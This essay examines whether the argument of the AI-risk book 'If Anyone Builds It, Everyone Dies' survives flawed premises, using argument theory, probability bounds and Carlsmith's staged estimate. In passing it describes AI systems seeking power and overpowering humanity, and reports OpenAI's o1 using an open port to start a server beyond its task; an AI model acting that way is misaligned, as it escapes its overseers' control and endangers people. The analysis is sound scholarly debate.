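# Can a case for catastrophic risk survive wrong premises, and how should advocates model skeptics?

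## The claim that a case can survive being mostly wrong, and the reply

A case for catastrophic risk is an argument that some event, such as a nuclear war, an accident in a particle collider, or the creation of an artificial intelligence that nobody can control, could kill a large part of humanity or all of it. Nobody can test this by experiment, so an advocate, meaning someone who argues publicly that the risk is serious, has to build the case out of forecasts, analogies and claims about how things work. An informed reader will usually think that some of these are wrong. In October 2025, there was a short and fairly sharp exchange about how much that matters on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI. The occasion was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), a book released the month before by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine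 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

On 10 October Ihor Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, complained that the book's critics were running together three propositions that deserve separate verdicts:

1. The arguments in the book are sound.
2. The title claim is true: if anyone builds it, everyone dies.
3. The policy is right, and the world should shut development down.

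Each of these, he wrote, has its own truth conditions and needs its own standard of evidence. But he kept seeing critics find fault with the arguments and then reject the title claim and the policy mostly on that basis.

Kendiukhov then wrote the sentence that drew the replies. He said Yudkowsky and Soares had made a compelling case that the title claim "still holds true" even if more than 95% of their specific arguments are incorrect. He finds the arguments "straightforward and valid", and uses the 95% hypothetically to express how many of them he thinks could fail without undermining the conclusion.

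His reason has to do with what a good outcome would require. The case doesn't rest on any single argument being ironclad, he wrote. It rests on humanity having to solve a whole collection of problems at once, under severe time pressure, where the problems are diverse, hard and independent of one another, and where people don't usually solve comparable problems in the way that superintelligence would demand. Picture a developer who has to get forty things right before switching on a machine. A critic who shows that the worry about item 12 was confused has struck one item off the list. The developer still has thirty-nine to go, and one failure is enough to ruin everything. On this picture critics can win argument after argument and leave the danger roughly where it was. (Kendiukhov calls the claim "conjunctive", which takes a moment to parse. Safety is the thing that needs a conjunction, with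 every problem solved. Disaster only needs one of them to stay unsolved.)

He closed by asking critics what they thought followed from the flaws in the arguments. They might think the flaws push the probability of the title claim below some threshold, or that a few bad arguments count heavily against a conclusion because argument quality is so closely correlated with truth. They might think the policy's downsides so great that only certainty could justify it, whereas he thinks a non-negligible probability is enough given the stakes. Or they might reject only the arguments, in which case he wanted them to say so.

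### What the book argues

Laura Hiscott set out the steps in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Developers start a modern AI system with billions of random numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts to improve the system's answers. The resulting system works, but nobody can tell from the weights how it will behave under a wide range of conditions. Training shapes the system's behavior directly, but shapes whatever drives that behavior only indirectly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often and passed on a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. An AI trained to win human approval could likewise end up with an internal preference that has as little to do with human welfare, and this would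 become plain only once the AI had enough power to satisfy it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to pursue its objectives with great persistence and to channel resources towards them. It could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they have other uses for the land. They also think humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence (an AI well beyond human ability across the board). They call predicting the details a "hard call" and predicting the outcome an "easy call", because nobody can say which moves Stockfish, a strong chess program, will make against a human player, but anyone can say that it will win.

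The "arguments in the book" are of several kinds. Some report things that happened. For example, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into computer systems to retrieve files, and when one of the servers wasn't running because of a programming mistake, o1 found an open port and started it. Others are analogies, such as the one about sugar, or forecasts about a conflict that has never taken place. Kendiukhov didn't say how he would count them, or whether refuting the evolution analogy should count as much as refuting an anecdote about a server. A percentage of arguments is an odd measure if the arguments differ this much in how much of the case they support.

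The thesis is also narrower than the title. The full thesis, reproduced on LessWrong's index page for posts about the book (*IABIED*, 2025), is that everyone dies if someone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. A LessWrong author who posts as Raemon relied on these conditions in *The title is reasonable* (2025), an earlier defense of the book. Suppose a reader expects interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, to advance until researchers can predict with reasonable confidence what the next generation of systems will do. Raemon pointed out that this reader hasn't contradicted the thesis, because the reader is assuming a better understanding of AI than today's. Some people who appear to disagree with the title claim actually disagree about whether the thesis's conditions will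 still apply when someone builds a superintelligence.

MIRI, the authors' institute, makes much the same case in *The Problem* and states how confident its research leadership is. They would put the chance of human extinction above 90% if no aggressive policy response comes soon.

### The replies

Two commenters on *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false* challenged the 95% claim from opposite sides.

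One of them largely believes the title claim but rejected this defense of it. This reader asked whether the figure was hyperbole, or whether Kendiukhov had really gone through a sample of at least fifty of the book's arguments and thought seriously about a world in which at most two of them are correct. The reader thought that such a world would have to be extraordinarily different, in major respects, from the one that the reader and the book's authors believe they live in, and that the title claim would be in serious doubt if even half of the arguments failed. The same objection applies to the example of the developer with forty items. Striking thirty-eight items off the list suggests that whoever drew it up misunderstood the machine, which is a reason to recheck the other two.

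The other reader is a skeptic, meaning someone who has encountered the case and thinks the catastrophe is unlikely. This reader more or less accepted the book's ending, putting the chance of doom at "maybe 80%" if a colossal superintelligence came to want even its smallest desires satisfied to the largest possible degree. But the reader didn't accept an earlier step in the argument, that anything likely to develop from modern methods would turn out that way.

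The skeptic then called Kendiukhov's core claim a dangerous way of thinking. No argument can be wrong about every claim of fact and still convince skeptics, the skeptic wrote, "because skeptics do not believe that they are wrong about the facts." The skeptic added that anyone who thinks otherwise, on any topic, has no model of the people who disagree, which is worse than having an inaccurate one, and suggested that such a person should probably stop looking for productive disagreement until they have fixed this.

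The same reader also remarked that if doom is likely and the book fails to make a strong case for it, it's hard to imagine an amount of criticism the book doesn't deserve. This remark got less emphasis but seems at least as good. Kendiukhov had treated the truth of the title claim as a reason to be relaxed about errors in the arguments. But somebody who thinks everyone's life depends on the public understanding that claim ought to be *less* forgiving of a bad argument for it.

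Other reviewers had already judged the propositions separately, in a way that doesn't fit Kendiukhov's complaint. Buck (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation, for a general audience, of the basic case for worrying about misaligned AI, and he would happily recommend the book to lay readers. But he wasn't persuaded of its thesis, because the authors don't address counterarguments he considers crucial, and he thought its recommendations were poor. He sees no tension between praising the explanation and rejecting the conclusion as the authors state it.

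### Supporting a conclusion and persuading a person

Buck's position is coherent, but explaining why requires a few terms, and people use the words at the center of the exchange ("sound", "compelling", "convince") loosely.

A premise is a claim offered in support of a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound one may have a true or a false conclusion. For example, "All whales are fish; all fish live in water; so all whales live in water" is valid but unsound, because whales are not fish, yet its conclusion is true. Showing that an argument is bad therefore doesn't show that its conclusion is false. This part of Kendiukhov's position is elementary logic, and nobody in the thread disputed it.

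Few arguments about the future are valid in this strict sense. Most have premises that, if true, make the conclusion more probable but don't guarantee it. A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. Their prior is the credence they held before weighing a particular argument or piece of evidence. MIRI's figure of over 90% is a credence, and so is the skeptic's 80%, though the latter is conditional on a certain kind of superintelligence existing.

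Suppose Anna and Ben are about to walk across a frozen lake after a thaw. A ranger drilled through the ice that morning and found it two centimeters thick, which is too thin to hold an adult. So the ice won't hold Anna. This argument is sound, and it supports its conclusion about as well as an argument can. But Anna crossed the lake every day last week, and she thinks rangers exaggerate to keep people off it. Hearing the argument raises her credence that the ice would break only from 2% to 3%. Ben never hears about the ranger. He hears the ice creak, reasons that ice creaks only when it's about to give way, and turns back. His premise is false, since thick ice also creaks when the temperature changes, but he is right that the ice is unsafe.

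Correcting Ben about creaking doesn't make the ice any thicker. Anna will probably keep walking even if somebody repeats the ranger's measurement more firmly.

Anna may have a better reason than stubbornness for her response. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander defends setting some arguments aside and keeping one's prior. He trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but not on infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks a sufficiently smooth talker could argue many people into anything, and that they are right to protect themselves by refusing to be convinced of beliefs that sound "weird". The claim that a computer program will kill everyone on Earth sounds weird to most people. A reader of the book might find no flaw in it, leave their credence unchanged, and still be behaving sensibly.

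Given this distinction, Kendiukhov and the skeptic disagree less directly than it first seems. Kendiukhov was mainly writing about whether the title claim is true, and the skeptic was writing about whether anybody who doubts it will come to believe it. Kendiukhov invited the confusion by defining sound arguments as "valid and persuasive", whereas logicians require them to be valid and have true premises. He also credited the authors with a *compelling* case that the claim would survive, without saying who would find it compelling. The skeptic also read him a little carelessly, replying to a claim about getting every fact wrong when Kendiukhov had imagined more than 95% of the arguments failing.

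Audiences also draw conclusions from how advocates talk about their own arguments. Two readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten once disagreed over a much milder case. Jonathan Vander Lugt held that someone who enters an argument knowing that 10% of their supporting points are incorrect can't be arguing in good faith. Nate Scheidler answered that a person can know that some of their arguments will be wrong without knowing which ones, and that only the very conceited would expect otherwise. Scheidler seems right about the logic, but Vander Lugt's reaction shows that admitting to even 10% can make a reader doubt an advocate's good faith. An advocate who tells doubters that the case would stand with 95% of its arguments gone may be saying something true while giving them a reason to stop listening.

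There are two questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. The first is whether the conclusion that a catastrophe is likely stays credible if the premises offered for it are false. The second is whether the case for that conclusion can still persuade an audience that rejects those premises, rightly or wrongly.

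## Which premises a conclusion depends on

Whether a conclusion stays credible after some of its premises fail depends on how those premises support it. Linked premises support the conclusion only together, so losing one removes the support. Convergent premises each give a separate reason, so losing one leaves the others. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) uses the example of a man who may have been swimming. One argument that he has is that his swimsuit is wet, and a wet swimsuit implies that its wearer has been swimming. These premises are linked because neither supports the conclusion without the other. Another argument is that his swimsuit is wet and his hair is plastered down. These premises are convergent because his hair would be a reason to think he had been swimming even if nobody had looked at the swimsuit.

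The main steps of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are mostly linked. An AI with preferences that nobody chose can't kill everyone if it is too weak to act on them, and an AI strong enough to defeat humanity is much less of a threat if it wants what people want. So the skeptic on LessWrong could more or less accept the book's ending and still reject its conclusion. The evidence for a single step is more often convergent. Someone who explains away o1's behavior with the server still has to answer any other reasons to expect AI systems to pursue their objectives persistently.

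### Taking a premise away

The obvious way to find out whether a conclusion depends on a premise is to remove the premise and see how much support is left. An analyst can suppose that the premise is false, or suspend it, which means treating it as an open question. The conclusion might then lose all its support, or keep some but not enough. Pairing the two ways of removing a premise with the two possible results gives four tests, which Yu and Zenker take, along with a fifth, from a list by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. On the fifth test, premises are linked if they are much stronger together than each is separately.

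The word "much" is important. An earlier version of the fifth test, by Stephen Thomas, counted premises as linked if removing one weakened the support at all. Yu and Zenker point out that this would make the wet suit and the plastered hair linked, because two signs of swimming are stronger evidence than one. Nearly every sensible argument would count as linked by that standard.

Vorobej (1994), in *The TRUE Test of Linkage*, started from what a critic wants to know. If an argument is linked, a critic can look for its weakest premise, knock it out, and go home. If it is convergent, the critic has to do this at least once more. He called his test TRUE, for Type Reduction Upon Elimination, and it uses three types of support. Premises can guarantee the conclusion, give it some support without guaranteeing it, or give it none. The analyst deletes one premise at a time and checks whether the remaining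 ones still give the same type of support. If at least one deletion lowers the type, the argument is linked. If no deletion does, it is convergent. (An argument whose premises give no support to begin with is neither.)

The first swimming argument guarantees its conclusion only if it includes the rule about wet suits. Without that rule, a wet suit is only a sign of swimming, so the argument gives a weaker type of support and is therefore linked. The second argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion even with both signs, and deleting either one leaves some support, so it is convergent. Vorobej also imagines an argument that all queens are rich because Queen Anne is rich, Queen Beatrix is rich, and so on through twenty-six queens to Queen Zenobia. Deleting Beatrix leaves twenty-five rich queens, who support the conclusion nearly as well.

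He deletes premises instead of supposing them false because a critic can make a premise unusable without refuting it, for example by showing that it is too controversial to rely on. Supposing a premise false is a special case, and it can give very different results. If Queen Beatrix is poor, there is a queen who isn't rich, and the other twenty-five can't support the conclusion.

TRUE can miss large losses of support in arguments about catastrophes. Hardly any of these arguments guarantee their conclusions, so nearly all belong to the middle type, which covers everything from a faint hint to near-certainty. Suppose a book raises a reader's credence from 10% to 90%, and deleting one premise would lower it to 15%. The remaining premises still give some support, so the argument can pass as convergent. Vorobej notes that one could identify more linked arguments by dividing support into finer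 types. But someone would then have to decide how large a drop matters, which is close to the question he designed the test to answer.

### Why the distinction is still in dispute

Yu and Zenker subtitled their paper "A Problem Unsolved". Theorists of argument usually want to work out an argument's structure before judging its strength. But all five tests on Walton's list depend on how an argument's strength changes when you remove a premise, so nobody can apply them without first judging that strength.

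This causes trouble even in the swimmer example. If the standard is "sufficient support", the wet suit must be sufficient by itself in the convergent argument and insufficient by itself in the linked one, although the suit and the conclusion are the same in both. The tests also require assumptions about the premises that remain when one is removed. If the remark about the hair is very implausible, removing the suit leaves the conclusion without enough support, so an argument that most people would call convergent counts as linked. Yu and Zenker don't deny that some premises depend on one another, but they object that nobody has defined this dependence without relying on a verdict about strength.

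Vorobej had already answered a similar objection. He wrote that judging an argument takes several stages, and that the critic can use an early judgment to decide where to look next. This answer is reasonable in practice, but accepting it means giving up on settling an argument's structure before judging it.

James Freeman, another theorist of argument, tried to avoid judgments of strength by looking at the rule that takes the arguer from premises to conclusion. Hitchcock (2015), in *Freeman’s Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*, gives an example: Petersen is a Swede, most Swedes are not Catholic, so Petersen is probably not Catholic. The premises are linked because they both mention the class of Swedes, which does not appear in the conclusion. Hitchcock thinks the criterion often works, but he also discusses an argument that Fred is male because Fred is an uncle, Fred is a father, and anyone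 who is either is male. Freeman counts these premises as linked, yet if Fred turns out to have no nieces or nephews, his being a father still shows that he is male.

A year earlier, *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (Hitchcock 2014) had rejected the search for a test based on suspending premises or finding them false. Hitchcock thinks the distinction is about how premises actually support a conclusion. Support is convergent if the premises can be divided into separately relevant reasons, and linked otherwise. Whether support is linked therefore doesn't determine how much a false premise weakens it. Suppose someone argues that life on Mars would have put its atmosphere into an unstable equilibrium, that the atmosphere is not in an unstable equilibrium, that Mars is an asteroid, and that there is therefore no life on Mars. The third premise is false, but the other two support the conclusion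 just as strongly without it. Hitchcock warns against assuming that refuting one premise refutes a linked argument, and says "we need to check and see" whether it does.

Advocates and skeptics of a case for catastrophic risk therefore both need to know how uncertain each premise is, how much the conclusion depends on it, and whether the other premises are likely to fail at the same time. It isn't enough for advocates to call the premises convergent or for skeptics to call them linked.

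### How uncertainty reaches the conclusion

The logician Ernest Adams studied how uncertainty passes from the premises of a valid argument to its conclusion. The uncertainty of a claim is the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its uncertainty can't be greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Two premises that are each 10% uncertain leave the conclusion at most 20% uncertain. The conclusion's uncertainty can reach the sum if the argument needs every premise, so ten premises that are each 90% likely to be true could leave the conclusion with a probability of zero.

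In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine (1975) examine how far redundant premises make a conclusion safer. Suppose a telephone survey identifies 1,000 people as Democrats, and each report is 2% uncertain. It would be rash to conclude that all 1,000 are Democrats, but safer to conclude that more than 900 are, because that conclusion doesn't depend on any particular report.

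To measure this kind of dependence, they call a set of premises essential if the conclusion no longer follows once the whole set is gone. An essential set is minimal if no smaller part of it is essential. The weight of a premise is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it. A premise that the argument can't do without has weight 1. If the argument can lose either of two premises but not both, each has weight 1/2. A premise that belongs to no minimal essential set, such as the one about Mars being an asteroid, has weight 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) uses the name "degree of essentialness" for this weight. With $U$ for uncertainty and $E$ for essentialness, the bound for a conclusion $C$ with premises $P_1, \dots, P_n$ is:

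$$U(C) \leq E(P_1)\,U(P_1) + \dots + E(P_n)\,U(P_n)$$

The bound holds because the conclusion can be false only if every premise in some minimal essential set is false, and the weights in such a set add up to at least 1.

In the survey, the conclusion fails only if at least 100 reports are wrong, so each report has a weight of 1/100. The bound is 1,000 × 1/100 × 2%, or 20%. It is this high because the errors might come in batches. If there is a one-in-five chance that 100 of the reports are wrong all at once, each report can still be only 2% uncertain. Most people would expect a much lower figure, since with independent errors about twenty reports would be wrong and a hundred wrong ones would be extremely unlikely.

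The same thing can happen with two complete arguments for one conclusion. Suppose Clara thinks the library will be shut on Monday, for these reasons:

- Monday is a staff-training day, and the library shuts on staff-training days.
- Electricians are rewiring the reading room on Monday, and the library shuts whenever they work there.

Each of the four premises is 10% uncertain. With only the first argument, its two premises each have weight 1, and the bound is 20%. With both arguments, the conclusion still follows unless each argument loses a premise, so every premise has weight 1/2. The bound is then 4 × 1/2 × 10%, which is also 20%, so Clara's second argument doesn't improve the guarantee.

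For example, Clara might have got both dates from the same noticeboard, which has a 10% chance of showing last month's notices, and both rules from a friend, who has a 10% chance of thinking about another branch. Either mistake would make both arguments fail. If the two mistakes never happen together, there is a 20% chance that Clara has no working argument for the library being shut.

Now suppose instead that all four premises come from unconnected sources and their failures are independent. Each argument works with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and fails with probability 19%. The chance that both fail is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6%. (The rules here are factual claims about the library's policy. Adams and Levine leave out "if" statements whose uncertainty is a conditional probability.)

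The difference between 20% and 3.6% comes from whether there is a shared error, meaning one mistaken assumption that makes several seemingly separate arguments fail together. Clara can discover this only by finding out where her premises came from, not by logic. Adams and Levine call inferences "deceptively deductive" when they look like pure logic but get their strength from an assumption of independence.

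When two arguments are not independent, adding the second can even weaken the case. Hitchcock repeats the philosopher John Pollock's example of a community whose members tend to confirm one another's statements only when those statements are fabricated. Two witnesses who agree in that community provide less support than either would alone.

### Twenty obstacles, nineteen of them imaginary

Kendiukhov's defense of the title claim also relies on redundancy. He thinks humanity has to solve many independent problems, so showing that one of them is imaginary doesn't weaken the case much. Suppose there are 20 independent obstacles and humanity overcomes each with probability 0.9. The chance of overcoming all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance of disaster even though each obstacle alone carries only a 10% chance.

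Now strike out obstacles as imaginary and leave everything else as it was:

| Obstacles left | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 1 | 10% |

Kendiukhov is partly right, because losing half the list weakens the case less than one might expect. But losing 95% of it leaves one obstacle and a 90% chance of survival, so the title claim goes from likely to unlikely.

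Kendiukhov could reply that the last remaining obstacle is much worse than the others. For the chance of disaster to stay at 88%, humanity's chance of overcoming that obstacle would have to be only 12%. Perhaps nobody can control what a superintelligence wants, and that alone may be enough. But then it matters a great deal *which* argument survives, and the 95% figure doesn't identify it. He could also reply that the list is much longer. Striking out 95% of 400 obstacles leaves 20, which brings the chance of disaster back to 88%. This reply depends on the number of obstacles left, which he didn't give.

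The best defense of his sentence is probably that an obstacle can exist even if the argument for it is bad, just as Ben's mistake about creaking didn't make the ice thicker. This is true, but the 88% came from assuming that all twenty obstacles exist. Somebody who has lost nearly all the arguments for them needs another reason to believe they all exist.

The calculation is also valid only if the obstacles are independent. Dangers from AI are unlikely to be, because many of them depend on the same view of what the AI would be like. The skeptic on LessWrong doubted that anything likely to develop from modern methods would want even its smallest desires satisfied as fully as possible. If there is a 50% chance that the skeptic is right, and in that case none of the twenty obstacles is real, the chance of disaster falls from 88% to 44%.

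Making the list longer barely helps. Forty obstacles raise the figure only to 49%, and no list can take it past 50%. But if an advocate finds evidence that lowers the chance of the shared error from 50% to 40%, the original twenty obstacles give 53%. An advocate in this position should stop adding obstacles and look for evidence about the assumption they all depend on.

### Finding out that a premise is false

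Real refutations rarely remove one obstacle and leave everything else as it was, though assuming so is convenient for a table. In one of Yu and Zenker's dialogues, Tony argues that a man has been swimming because his suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Nancy replies that she saw his hair and it was dry, and Tony withdraws the point about the hair. He still has the wet suit, but dry hair is evidence that the man hasn't been swimming, so Tony's conclusion has less support than if nobody had looked at the hair.

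Adding a premise can weaken an argument even if the premise isn't false. Hitchcock considers an argument that doctors shouldn't deceive patients about their condition, because everyone would agree on reflection that things would be worse if the public knew doctors were allowed to. The arguer then adds a general principle that deception is not justified under such conditions. Hitchcock thinks a reader who finds the principle questionable should consider the argument weak at best, although the same reader might reasonably have found it moderately strong without the principle.

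Suppose Clara phones the library and learns that Monday is not a staff-training day. If her sources are unconnected, the argument about the electricians is as good as before. But if both dates came from the noticeboard, she has learned that the noticeboard is out of date, and the electricians probably aren't coming on Monday either. Adams and Levine make the general point that a change in one premise's probability leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged only if they are statistically independent of it.

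The list of obstacles works the same way. Suppose there is still a 50% chance that a shared error makes all twenty imaginary, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance of being imaginary for an unrelated reason. The chance of disaster is then 42%. A critic picks one obstacle at random and shows that it is imaginary. This result was certain if there is a shared error and had only a 10% chance otherwise, so the probability of a shared error rises from 50% to 91%, and the chance of disaster falls to 8%. Deleting the obstacle without updating the probability of a shared error would leave the chance of disaster at 42%, to the nearest percent. If the obstacle had turned out to be real, this would have ruled out the shared error and raised the chance of disaster to 85%.

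How much one refutation matters depends on how common ordinary mistakes are. If each obstacle had a 50% chance of being imaginary for unrelated reasons, the critic's discovery would lower the chance of disaster only from 32% to 21%. The effect also depends on what the critic has found. A wrong detail in the story about o1 and the server gives little reason to doubt the rest of the book, but evidence that training reliably gives AI systems the preferences their developers intended would undermine most of it.

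With either set of numbers, a reader who found that nineteen of the twenty obstacles were imaginary would be almost certain of a shared error, and would expect the twentieth to be imaginary too. The commenter made much the same point without the arithmetic, saying that a world with so few correct arguments would have to be extraordinarily different from the one the book's authors believe they live in. Kendiukhov's claim is easier to defend if "incorrect" only means that the authors argued badly for something that may still be true. A critic who shows this has removed a premise, as Vorobej's test does, but hasn't yet shown that the world differs from the authors' description.

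## Breaking a forecast into stages

Kendiukhov counted the problems humanity has to solve, whereas skeptics tend to count the things that have to go wrong. For everyone to die in the way that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes, somebody has to build a superintelligence, ordinary training has to leave it with dangerous preferences, cleverer methods have to fail as well, governments have to miss or ignore the warning signs, and the AI has to win. If each of these five steps has a 90% chance, the chance of all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. At 80% each it is 33%, so a reader who thinks the book is probably right about every step can still conclude that humanity will probably survive.

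The multiplication comes from the chain rule of probability. For three stages it is:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each stage after the first needs a conditional probability, which is its probability assuming all the earlier stages have happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance of snow tomorrow, and the local school closes on 60% of snowy days and never otherwise. The chance that it snows and the school closes is 20% × 60%, or 12%. Multiplying the 20% by the school's overall chance of closing tomorrow, which is also 12%, would give 2.4%, a fifth of the right answer.

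### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, according to his explanation reproduced in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported.

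Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, so Trump's win doesn't by itself show that Silver's estimate was unreasonable. Yudkowsky objected to how Silver reached it. He called the mistake the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" and divided it into three errors, in a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes at length in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

One error is to multiply probabilities that don't take success at the earlier stages into account. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured Trump as he seemed in August 2015 and asked how that candidate would do in the spring. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already won everything up to March. To see how much this can matter, suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary one, with a 45% chance of surviving each. His chance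 at the first stage is then 50%, as Silver assumed. But every stage he survives makes it more likely that he is the strong kind, so his chances at the next five rise to 55%, 62%, 71%, 79% and 86%. Multiplying all six gives him an 8% chance of the nomination, about five times the result of multiplying six 50% chances.

Yudkowsky added that people who know they should do this still don't go far enough. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's mind much less than watching him win them. (Even watching can be slow to work. Six months before conceding that Trump would be the nominee, Silver still put his odds at "considerably" less than 20%. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* dates the period in which a forecaster could have recognized Trump as a serious contender to between July 2015 and January 2016, as his lead lasted.)

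Another error is to treat optional stages as required. The chain rule gives the probability that every stage on the list happens. If the outcome can happen another way, the product is only a lower bound on its probability. Yudkowsky didn't think this error contributed much to Silver's mistake, but he said he had often seen it elsewhere.

The remaining error is avoiding extreme probabilities. People asked to estimate the probability of a stage tend to choose a number in the middle of the range, so an author who lists enough stages can drive "the apparent probability of anything down to zero", even when the reader supplies the numbers. Yudkowsky wrote that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

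None of these is a fault in the chain rule, which is a theorem. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is a little unfortunate because it encourages people to dismiss an estimate just because it has stages. A critic still has to show which number is wrong or which route is missing.

### Kaufman's defense

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of how likely cryonics was to work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called Kaufman's page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

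Kaufman answered each charge. He had used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote. For instance, his figure for the cryonics organization going out of business was the chance of this happening given that society had not collapsed. He had also tried to imagine the later stages properly. He gave a low probability to revival being too expensive, because a civilization able to simulate a frozen brain would probably have very cheap computing. He put the main alternative route, physical revival of the body, below 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He also wanted cryonics to work and had fixed the probability at which he would sign up before building the model, so he was not a motivated skeptic.

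He conceded more on the middling numbers. His first version had so many "other" categories that it gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unspecified reasons, and he had to correct this. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen the earlier stages happen, and counted this as a reason to take staged predictions less seriously.

Kaufman's broader point was that two bad examples aren't enough to judge whether the method usually helps. Businesses often use it to predict how many people will become customers. They estimate the proportion who pass each step along the way and multiply, which in Kaufman's view works far better than guessing the final proportion directly. This is a good defense of the method in general, but it transfers badly to catastrophes. A business can count how many people pass each step, and it soon finds out if its estimate was wrong. Forecasters have no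 such data on how often civilizations keep control of their first superintelligence.

Philosophers of religion had the same dispute about events in the past. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga considered the historical case for Christian doctrine, which argues in steps from the existence of God to God's wish to reveal something to humanity and then to the resurrection of Jesus. He argued that multiplying even generous probabilities for each step leaves the conclusion too uncertain to support firm belief. Timothy and Lydia McGrew replied that Plantinga had not used all the evidence at every step. If testimony is evidence for the resurrection, it is also evidence that God exists, so the probability of the first step should already take it into account.

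A mountaineering example illustrates the McGrews' point. A photograph of a climber on the summit is also evidence that she reached base camp, so it would be a mistake to multiply by the chance we gave her of reaching base camp before we saw the photograph. Forecasters have no such evidence from the future, so the McGrews' reply helps an advocate of AI risk less than it helps a defender of miracles. But evidence available today can still bear on several stages at once.

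### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He worries that such systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any objective. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it doesn't have to kill everyone.

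All of his premises concern the period before 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
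| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and asked readers to treat it as tentative. His low-end and high-end numbers for the premises gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

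He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and discussed the same dangers. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, which makes 5% a lower bound. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for this. But he pointed out that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who estimates a 30% chance of AI takeover without breaking it into stages may not have noticed everything a takeover would require.

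As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones then cause an existential catastrophe (20%). These also multiply to about 5%. He gave this check little weight, since he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

### Soares's objection

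Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's answers. Soares praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought this figure was much too low. He gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

Soares suspected that the form of the argument had produced Carlsmith's answer. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage something like 50%, so an argument with *n* stages will tend towards a probability of 1 in 2^n, whatever it is about. That is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares then gave his own probabilities for the six premises. His quick numbers came to 69%, down from 77%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy too.

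Doubling the number of stages lowered Soares's estimate by 8 percentage points. He and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart on either version, so most of their disagreement has to come from the numbers they gave the stages. Soares could answer that Carlsmith's numbers were low because he was trying to look uncertain. Carlsmith's explanation was that he was more optimistic than Soares about many separate questions, including how hard it is to make AI safe, how suddenly its abilities will grow and how competently the world will respond, and that these differences add up. They would have to argue about those questions directly to find out who is right.

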